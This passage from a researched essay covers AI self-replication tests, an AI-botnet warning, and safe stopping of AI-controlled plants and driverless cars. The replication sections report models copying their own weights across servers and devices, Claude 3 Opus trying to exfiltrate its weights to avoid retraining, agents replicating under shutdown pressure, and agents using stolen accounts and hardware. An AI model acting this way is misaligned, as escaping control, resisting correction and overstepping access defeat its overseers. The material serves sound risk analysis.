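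The main obstacle came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but the second agent it started to do the copying found the model's files in only 26 per cent. According to Air and colleagues, failures after that handover usually happened because the agent ran out of working memory or a transfer timed out. Better software around the model could probably fix many of these failures.

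The copies could also copy themselves, though less often. A successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B produced a second copy in 9 per cent of runs, and the second produced a third in 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce another. A program can easily make 17 attempts, but the failures might expose it on a monitored network.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had rented and prepared all four machines and ended the test after the third copy.

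In these tests each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. This gives a rough figure, under easy conditions, for E, the time a system needs to establish itself elsewhere. It is close to the 40 minutes assumed for the invented cloud agent. Companies take far longer to notice intruders. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

But the conditions were very easy. Each target had a single, simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. It also had the right chips, and the agent had the target's name in advance. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. They think the main obstacle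 outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, poorly protected servers with suitable chips, and they did not test this.

### Whether a system would try

These tests measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to replicate. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen attempts when they gave the agent a reason to replicate. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate when they had to keep a service running under pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a similar test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services the agent has started.

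In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The researchers had staged the opportunity, so no weights left the company.

These results suggest that present models rarely try to replicate without a specific trigger. This is only partly reassuring, because someone could supply the trigger on purpose. Criminals have deliberately released worms for decades, and whoever runs an open-weight model decides what to ask of it.

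Companies have reduced the weight their safety rules give to replication while scores on replication tests were rising. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

### How unlimited the cloud is

Cloud storage is nearly unlimited. Large providers charge roughly $20 to $25 a month to keep a terabyte, so almost anyone could afford to store the weights of the largest open models in several places.

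Running a one-terabyte model for 30 days would cost more than a thousand times as much as storing the file. The H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice 16, because servers usually hold eight each. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two, so 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $29,000 to $46,000 for 30 days. Qwen3.6-27B is much cheaper to run because it fits on one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, but a thousand copies would still cost around $1 million a month.

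Money alone doesn't guarantee the chips. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that they are in limited supply and under export restrictions, and he thinks an AI would need human help to get many more. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. Cloud companies commonly give new customers a low quota of such chips, sometimes zero, and make them apply for more. They also ask for a means of payment and may ask for proof of identity, and each of these checks gives someone a chance to refuse.

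An agent could avoid the checks by using an existing account. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes this possibility in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The agent would run on outside hardware that it paid for, or that someone else paid for without knowing the agent was there. ROME did something similar on a small scale when it mined cryptocurrency with its developer's processors.

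A thief using a stolen account is still limited by its quota, and the owner gets the bill. A small firm would surely notice an extra $5,000 by the end of the month. A large AI developer might not, because it runs thousands of such chips and one more model looks like ordinary work. OpenAI took ten days to find the last running version of its own research model, even though it was looking.

So the cloud is fairly close to "unlimited" for storing a dormant copy, but far from it for running many active ones. Someone trying to stop such a system could use billing and quotas to cut off nearly all its activity and still leave behind a stored copy, which would do nothing until a person or program started it again.

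### Television boxes

An AI model running on household devices would face no quotas or computing bills. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could run on such devices. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all, and ran a model from Google's Gemma family across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article that quotes Anthropic's post at length. At that speed, about 18 words a minute, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to complete a break-in would need about three days.

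The tests also covered the full cycle of finding a device, getting in, installing a model and moving on to the next device. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that small models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the steps but not reliably all of them in a row. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the tests that completed the cycle, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Freedom Bunker reports that it reached all eight test devices in four of five trials.

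The researchers had left the devices unlocked, so breaking in was trivial, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each one. It therefore did not copy itself, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread at once.

Anthropic expects a small model to be able to do what GLM-5.2 did by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. It warned that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down, since there's no centralized point to shut off". The forecast is a fairly modest extrapolation over a few months, but it predicts success in a test with protections removed. Spreading across real household devices would be harder, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*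 notes that the experiments did not demonstrate it. They did not show copying through commercial data centres either.

Differences between machines may give less protection against AI worms than against ordinary ones. An ordinary worm usually works only on the kinds of machine it was written for, and Conficker infected only Windows. In Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion weights ran on eight of nine types of hardware, and small models could configure devices unfamiliar to them. An AI worm able to adapt like this could hide on many more machines.

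In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found it worrying even under controlled conditions, because there may be no single place to shut down a worm that improvises and depends on no central service. They disagree less than it seems, because Martin is talking about what Anthropic showed and Li about what would follow if the small models caught up.

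In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is a small model by Anthropic's definition, copied its own weights and kept going without a central server. But it needed a data-centre chip to do so, and work that took less than an hour on that chip might take weeks at the speed of the television boxes.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Much of this effort is unnecessary with an open-weight model, because many people have already downloaded the weights to their computers. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent noticed this and downloaded the published weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Hugging Face could block such a download, but it couldn't block downloads from the many other places that may hold the file.

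Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if every holder agreed to delete it, no one could verify that they had, since a copy could be hidden on a disk in a drawer. The same problem would arise between governments over an unreleased model once other countries knew it existed. He adds that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use is much harder than controlling its creation.

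The developer of an open model can't make anyone install a correction. Safeguards built into the model don't solve this, because people can remove safety training by training the model further.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and withholding the model from criminals would have meant withholding it from those investigators too. The case for caution is stronger for models that could do serious damage on their own, because publication can't be undone, while a developer that waits can still publish later.

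Defenders can use software to recognise a plain copy of a model's file, because it is identical to the original. But anyone can alter the weights slightly or compress them, and the software may no longer recognise the copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores models that write the program and training material for a successor instead of copying their own weights, so each generation could differ from the last. The models had only 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, few enough to train afresh each time, and their only skill was repeating this process. A large model would have to train a successor on everything it knows, which would take far more computing power than a hijacked television box has.

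### Spread against removal

Whether copies persist depends on two rates. Let g be the share of new copies that existing ones add each day and r the share that people remove. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is roughly

N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − r)t)

If copies grow by 10 per cent a day, the population halves in about 14 days when people remove 15 per cent a day, and doubles in about 14 days when they remove 5 per cent. The table starts from 1,000 copies. Its last row uses the median clean-up rate for Conficker, which works out at about 0.13 per cent a day.

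| Added per day | Removed per day | Copies after 14 days | Copies after 56 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | about 500 | about 60 |
| 10% | 5% | about 2,000 | about 16,000 |
| 10% | 0.13% | about 4,000 | about 250,000 |

Anthropic expects a slow replicator to double in a matter of days. If that meant three days, people would have to remove about 23 per cent of all copies every day to keep the number level, which is more than 170 times the rate for Conficker. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Conficker figure subtracts reinfections from removals and few people saw any urgency in removing a worm that no longer did anything. People would presumably try harder to remove an active AI, but the job would fall to the owners of television boxes and small servers, most of whom don't know what is running on them.

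The formula also ignores the limit on the supply of machines, a limit that helps the defenders. Conficker stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable computers. A large model would run out much sooner, because few servers on the internet have suitable chips. If only 10,000 were suitable and poorly protected, a population that doubled every three days would fill them in 40 days and then stop growing. Securing those servers in advance would do more good than hunting for copies faster afterwards.

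Much of the removal depends on people other than the developer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from agents in open environments with no central authority. In open environments, control passes from the organisation that deployed the agents to shared infrastructure and collective action. The Conficker Working Group was a good example of such collective action, but it still left a million machines infected. Some researchers have therefore studied more drastic government measures against widespread copies, such as cutting off power or networks.

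### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes the warning that drew the most attention. Amodei imagined a more capable version of the group of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*), with damage possibly in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not predict that a swarm would do this.

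Security specialists objected most to the words "entire internet". Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet has no central switch because it connects billions of devices through routers from many manufacturers, running different operating systems. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a complete takeover nearly impossible and expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality.

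Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to run because it uses hijacked devices. A swarm of AI agents also needs a model and the chips to run it. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while an open model requires somebody to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

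Anthropic's October tests partly address Lee's point, since hijacked devices would supply computing for free, but only for a slow, weak model. An agent as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face still needs data-centre chips, whose owners can switch them off. A single powerful model could direct millions of hijacked devices that run no AI themselves, but that botnet would have a centre, as Coreflood did. A highly capable swarm with no centre would need thousands of stolen data-centre chips, and nobody has shown how it would keep them once their owners noticed.

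Misra's point about diversity is a good reason to doubt a total takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt widespread damage, because many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an incident could be a disaster without involving the whole internet.

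Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models and competes with companies that publish open ones, including the makers of the models it tested. That is a reason for outsiders to repeat the October experiments, though Palisade had found much the same trend five months earlier.

Taken literally, the warning goes well beyond the evidence. The word "persistent" is its best-supported part. Botnets persisted for years before anyone added AI to them, and in July 2025 Google told a US court that it had dismantled one that had grown from 74,000 Android television devices in 2023 to over 10 million. An AI-run botnet of that size within a year is conceivable, particularly if criminals build it on purpose. The dates are much less certain because they depend on whether small models learn to complete the whole sequence against devices that nobody has unlocked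 for them. As of October 2026, they could not reliably complete it even against unlocked devices.

Fear of such a botnet can also mislead people. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority suffered separate failures. The Homeland Security Secretary was 98 per cent certain that these were not cyberattacks, but he repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigators pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

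## AI in industrial plant: Google's data-centre cooling and the problem of a safe stop

The agents and worms described so far acted on computers and data. AI systems also control pumps, fans and valves in industrial plants, where a process can become dangerous if its controller stops. Data centres carry this risk because their chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat and need cooling for as long as they run. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling at several of its data centres.

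### From advice to control

Google started with a tool that only gave advice. In 2014 its engineers used sensor readings to model a data centre's energy use under different settings. Joe Kava, who ran the data centres, said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* that he still wanted engineers to review the recommendations. Google (2016) later reported that a system developed with DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Staff still decided whether to follow each recommendation.

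Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators found the AI's recommendations useful but too much work to carry out, and asked whether they could get the savings without making the changes by hand. The system that followed chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person who spent two minutes checking each choice would need almost ten hours a day. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said he believed that no autonomous industrial control system had run on this scale before.

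Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The software rejects any combination that would break a safety limit or whose effects it can't predict with confidence, then picks the one that should use the least energy. It sends these settings to the data centre, where the ordinary control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

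The operators define the limits in the cloud software, and the local system has a second set. A fault in the cloud would still have to get past the local check. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two checks use separate sensors. If both rely on the same sensors, one faulty thermometer could mislead both.

Operators can end AI control at any time. The system also hands over control automatically if it breaks a limit, and does so gradually to avoid a sudden change in the plant. In either case, the cooling goes back to the fixed rules that ran it before. This makes the decision to stop much easier than it was for OpenAI's staff in June 2026, because after a false alarm Google only uses some extra electricity.

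Knowing when to use the override is harder. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. After looking more closely, they decided the change was right. Overriding it on instinct would have wasted energy, but operators who see several such episodes may stop checking the AI's changes closely.

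Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. This is less than the 40 per cent reported in 2016, partly because Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings for safety. The figures may also not be directly comparable, since the 40 per cent was a maximum and the 30 per cent an average. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would save more energy but leave less room for error.

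### Writing down the limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that shows in more detail how such limits work. The experiment, run with Trane, a supplier of building controls, adapted Google's method for two sites. One was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

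The system controlled 12 settings, such as the number of pumps running and the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. In each cycle it considered up to 100,000 combinations. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the software took the average of their predictions (μ) and a measure of how much they disagreed (σ). For an upper limit u on some measurement, it kept a combination only if

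μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks predict 44.2°F for one combination and disagree by 0.5, the software adds the two figures to get 44.7 and accepts the combination. If they predict 43.9°F for another but disagree by 1.5, the total is 45.4 and the software rejects it, although its predicted temperature is lower. The software usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5 per cent of cycles, or about 14 times a day, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result.

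The networks trained on new data every day, so their behaviour could drift away from what their developers had tested. But 59 of the limits applied directly to the settings and sat outside the networks, so training could not change them. Another 24 applied to the results, such as water temperature, and gave weaker protection because they depended on the networks predicting correctly.

Listing the limits was difficult. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write down all such situations in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the system with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the ordinary controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues found many of these problems by comparing the AI's choices with the ordinary controller's, and loosened the limits with Trane's help.

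The ordinary controller ran each building by default, and the AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The AI lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the allowed margin or failed to produce an action. Either company could also end its control manually, and someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. Microsoft had no such safeguard when a staff mistake put its chatbot Tay back online.

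Over three months at each of two sites, the AI used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the ordinary controller. For one of the sites, Luo and colleagues also show how often each controller kept within its limits, and the two did so about equally often. The AI was also easy to control because it could act in so few ways. It could send 12 numbers to a building, each within a fixed range. It had no command line and no passwords to other services, so it could not establish itself elsewhere.

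### Cooling systems in 2026

Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes Google's system in the present tense and repeats the 40 per cent saving reported ten years earlier. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, calls that figure the industry's best-known benchmark. It warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators would save.

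Similar products are now fairly common. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), a survey of companies that supply data centres, found that 37 per cent offered AI features and another 25 per cent were developing them, with cooling among the leading uses. Some of these features may only give advice, so the survey doesn't show how many of them control equipment.

Operators are wary of going that far. In an Uptime survey of more than 600 operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, one in three would trust AI to control equipment and 14 per cent would trust it to change equipment configurations. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) found that most would accept it for analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance. Techstrong IT reports that the share who think AI makes a site more efficient fell from 58 to 52 per cent in the 2026 survey.

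### When "off" is dangerous

Switching off Google's AI is safe because the ordinary controller keeps the cooling running. If operators also switched off that controller, the pumps could stop while the servers kept producing heat, and in a densely packed room the servers could overheat within minutes.

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a plant will not hurt anyone. A circular saw is in a safe state when it stands still with the power off, but a chemical reactor may still be dangerous after its power is cut. If the reaction inside gives off heat, closing the supply of ingredients doesn't stop what is already in the vessel from reacting, so the operators have to keep cooling the vessel and may have to release pressure.

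Nuclear reactors are an extreme example. Just after the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat. An hour later the figure is somewhat over 1 per cent, which is more than 30 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three of them melted down.

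Designers therefore decide in advance what each part will do if it loses power or its control signal. A spring might close the fuel valve on a furnace, and another might open the cooling-water valve on a reactor. A relief valve needs no computer because pressure alone opens it. Sometimes the safe response depends on the emergency. A ventilation fan should usually keep running after a gas leak, but it can feed a fire.

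For physical plant, the time to stop must include the time it takes for something else to take over and hold the process in a safe state. Suppose an AI system starts giving a reactor too little cooling, and the reactor will reach a dangerous temperature in 12 minutes. The operators notice after three minutes, take two to decide what to do and one to switch off the AI. If they then need ten minutes to restore the cooling by hand, the total is 16 minutes and they are too late. If an ordinary controller can restore it in one minute, the total is seven minutes and they are in time.

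### A separate system for emergencies

Many hazardous plants also have a *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves or switches that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. For example, an ordinary controller might hold a vessel at a pressure of 10 bar. If the pressure reaches 15 bar, the safety system closes the feed and opens a vent, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. The safety system may go years without acting. Because it does so little, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than they could test a system that runs the whole plant.

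The safety system needs its own sensors because a controller can keep its readings within limits while the plant itself is outside them. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer in the shared pipe. The AI learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the water in the shared pipe to exactly the 45°F limit. This was sensible because the limit applied to the main thermometer. But if the main thermometer had been faulty, the AI would have kept that thermometer's reading within the limit while the water was too warm. A safety system that used the same thermometer would also have failed to detect the problem.

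Some invented figures show how much independence is worth. Say the ordinary controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both happen together about once in 1,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

Now suppose that one in 20 of the controller's failures also disables the safety system, because they share a sensor, a power supply or a network:

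0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006 a year

That is about once in 170 years, although neither system has become less reliable on its own.

An AI that saves energy can also raise the risk if it runs the plant closer to its limits, because the plant may then need its safety system more often. If dangerous failures happened every two years instead of every ten, even a fully independent safety system would still allow an accident about once in 200 years. This is a good reason to start with a narrow range of settings, as Google did.

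### Triton

These calculations assume that failures are accidental, but an attacker who can reach both systems can make them fail together. In 2017 attackers got malicious software, later known as Triton, into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack did not involve AI. With the software, the attackers could change what the safety controllers would do in an emergency. The plant might then have run normally for months without protection, because a disabled safety system looks much like a working one until it is needed.

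The attackers' software accidentally caused a fault in the safety controllers, which shut down the plant, as they were designed to. When this first happened, in June, staff took it for an equipment failure and restarted the plant. After it happened again in August, investigators found the software. Alibaba's team at first made a similar mistake with ROME.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) uses Triton to illustrate the danger of unpatched flaws in safety equipment. It notes that operators put off installing patches because doing so often means halting production. Patching would help, but the safety controller would still be reachable from another network. Companies usually make such connections so that engineers can check the equipment or change its program from their desks. A connection that only sends readings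 out would be enough for checking the equipment. For program changes, a plant can require someone to turn a physical key at the controller before it accepts a new program.

An AI agent with access to a plant's engineering network could use the same connection, and it could cause an explosion without aiming to. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how a test was scored, and an agent told to keep production running might similarly treat the safety system as an obstacle. Nobody has reported such a case, but the possibility is a strong reason to keep agents and safety systems on separate networks.

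### AI in simulated industrial attacks

Britain's AISI has used a seven-step simulation called "Cooling Tower" to test whether AI models can attack an industrial control system by themselves. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the plant, before they reached the industrial controls.

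A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed that attack in three of ten.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The conditions were also easy, because the networks were small and undefended and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In a real plant, somebody might have noticed the intrusion and cut the connection or switched to manual control. AISI says it plans to add active defences to its tests.

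The result still matters for planning, because a plant operator who relied on the April result would have been out of date within weeks, even though both versions had the same name. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier failures also suggest that separating office computers from the plant protected it, at least in the simulation, and that operators shouldn't weaken that separation to accommodate an AI service.

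### The guidance of December 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with two other American agencies and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies published the document on 3 December 2025 as voluntary advice for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

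Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a plant needs it, to set up rules and testing for it, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It advises operators to check, before buying an AI system, whether an established technology would do the job. It also advises them to ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, to let the operator switch it off, and to say whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. This last point matters because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to function.

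CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance what thresholds would trigger this and include the AI's possible failures in their emergency plans. They should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that they can identify the system responsible more quickly when something goes wrong.

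The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They expect such models to be used mainly in business networks, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. They also advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them.

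Google's cooling system only partly fits this advice. It can fall back to ordinary control, as the agencies ask, but its cloud service needs regular access into the plant to send new settings every five minutes, and no person approves each change. The agencies partly allow for this, since they also suggest thresholds at which a person must step in. Thresholds are more realistic than 288 approvals a day, which would soon become a formality. But a threshold brings in a person only for the problems its designers expected, and Luo and colleagues found these hard to list.

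### Manual skill and the case for automation

People also cause accidents. Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) says that failure to follow established procedures remains the leading cause of data-centre outages due to human error. A controller that checks every limit every five minutes doesn't skip steps through fatigue or haste. Engineers have long trusted safety instrumented systems, which act automatically, with the most urgent decisions in a plant because people can be too slow to make them.

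That record supports automation that follows a few fixed rules and that engineers can test fully, but it is weaker evidence for systems that learn. Gamble and Gao, and Luo and colleagues, report energy savings, but neither group compares accident rates with those of human operators. The best evidence on safety is that the AI in Luo's experiment kept within its limits about as often as the ordinary controller. According to Uptime's outage analysis, more automation can cause different kinds of problems. Operators also seem to be losing some of their optimism. In Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), 40 per cent see reduced human error as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points in a year.

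A learning system could well be safer than a tired person at a control panel if it works within fixed limits, with an ordinary controller to fall back on and a separate safety system backing up both. The benefit shrinks if the people who have to take over no longer know how. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook dangers that the AI also misses. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as readings from a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or their own senses.

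Operators get little practice at taking over if the automation works well. Suppose an AI system hands control to its operators twice a year and six people share the shifts. Each of them will take over about once every three years, probably during an emergency. The ten minutes allowed for restoring the reactor's cooling by hand would then be optimistic.

Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily to compare them fairly, so the fallback ran every other day and any fault in it would have shown up quickly. A plant could run its fallback one day a week for the same purpose. If the AI normally saved 13 per cent, the average saving would drop to about 11 per cent, a small loss in return for knowing that the fallback works. This would test only the automatic fallback, so staff who may have to work the valves themselves would need separate drills.

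## Robots and driverless cars: when stopping is itself a hazard

Engineers can choose a safe state for an industrial plant in advance because the plant stays where it is. A robot or a car moves, so the safest way to stop it depends on where it is and who is nearby. On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped as a precaution during a power cut, and some got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews.

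### How an emergency stop works

On a typical industrial machine, the red emergency button is part of a circuit that must stay closed for the motors to run. Pressing the button opens the circuit. A cut wire also opens it, so the machine stops instead of running with a button that doesn't work. The button stays down until someone releases it by hand, and the machine then needs a separate command to restart.

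The emergency stop button is a last resort. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, calls it a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the guards and other protection that should keep people out of danger.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately and lets the machine coast to a stop, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes as an uncontrolled stop. Category 1 is a controlled stop that uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts their power. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but it leaves the power on afterwards so the machine can hold its position or start again at once.

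According to the guide *Stop Categories*, an emergency stop may be category 0 or 1, which cut the machine's power, but not category 2, which leaves it on. A machine that still has power can move again if its controller fails. But the guide warns that parts that move up and down may fall when the power goes off, and may need a mechanical brake to hold them.

### A walking robot and a car

A robot on two legs stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so the robot collapses, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button or down a flight of stairs. A category 1 stop gives it a second or two to crouch before the power is cut. That is usually better, but not if the robot is crushing someone's hand or if the software that should make it crouch has gone wrong. Designers can limit the damage from faulty software with a timer that cuts the power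 after two seconds, whatever the robot is doing.

The standard covers machines, not road vehicles, but the same choice arises in a car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second. Firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, stops it in about three seconds and 19 metres. If the motor lost power and nothing applied the brakes, the car might slow at only 0.3 metres per second squared and roll for 46 seconds and 320 metres.

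| Category | Power | Walking robot | Moving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Off at once | Falls over | Rolls on unless the brakes apply themselves |
| 1 | Off after it has stopped | Crouches, then goes limp | Brakes or pulls over, then cannot move |
| 2 | Stays on | Stands and keeps its balance | Waits, and can still make way for an ambulance |

Keeping the power on works only as long as the battery lasts. In July 2026, driverless taxis stuck in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

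Developers of driverless cars use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't continue, typically parked at the side of the road. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it can be more dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

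### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had more than 800 driverless taxis in the San Francisco area when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

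Waymo gave a timeline of the power outage in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). It detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 3 pm it began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. It resumed service the next day in areas that had power.

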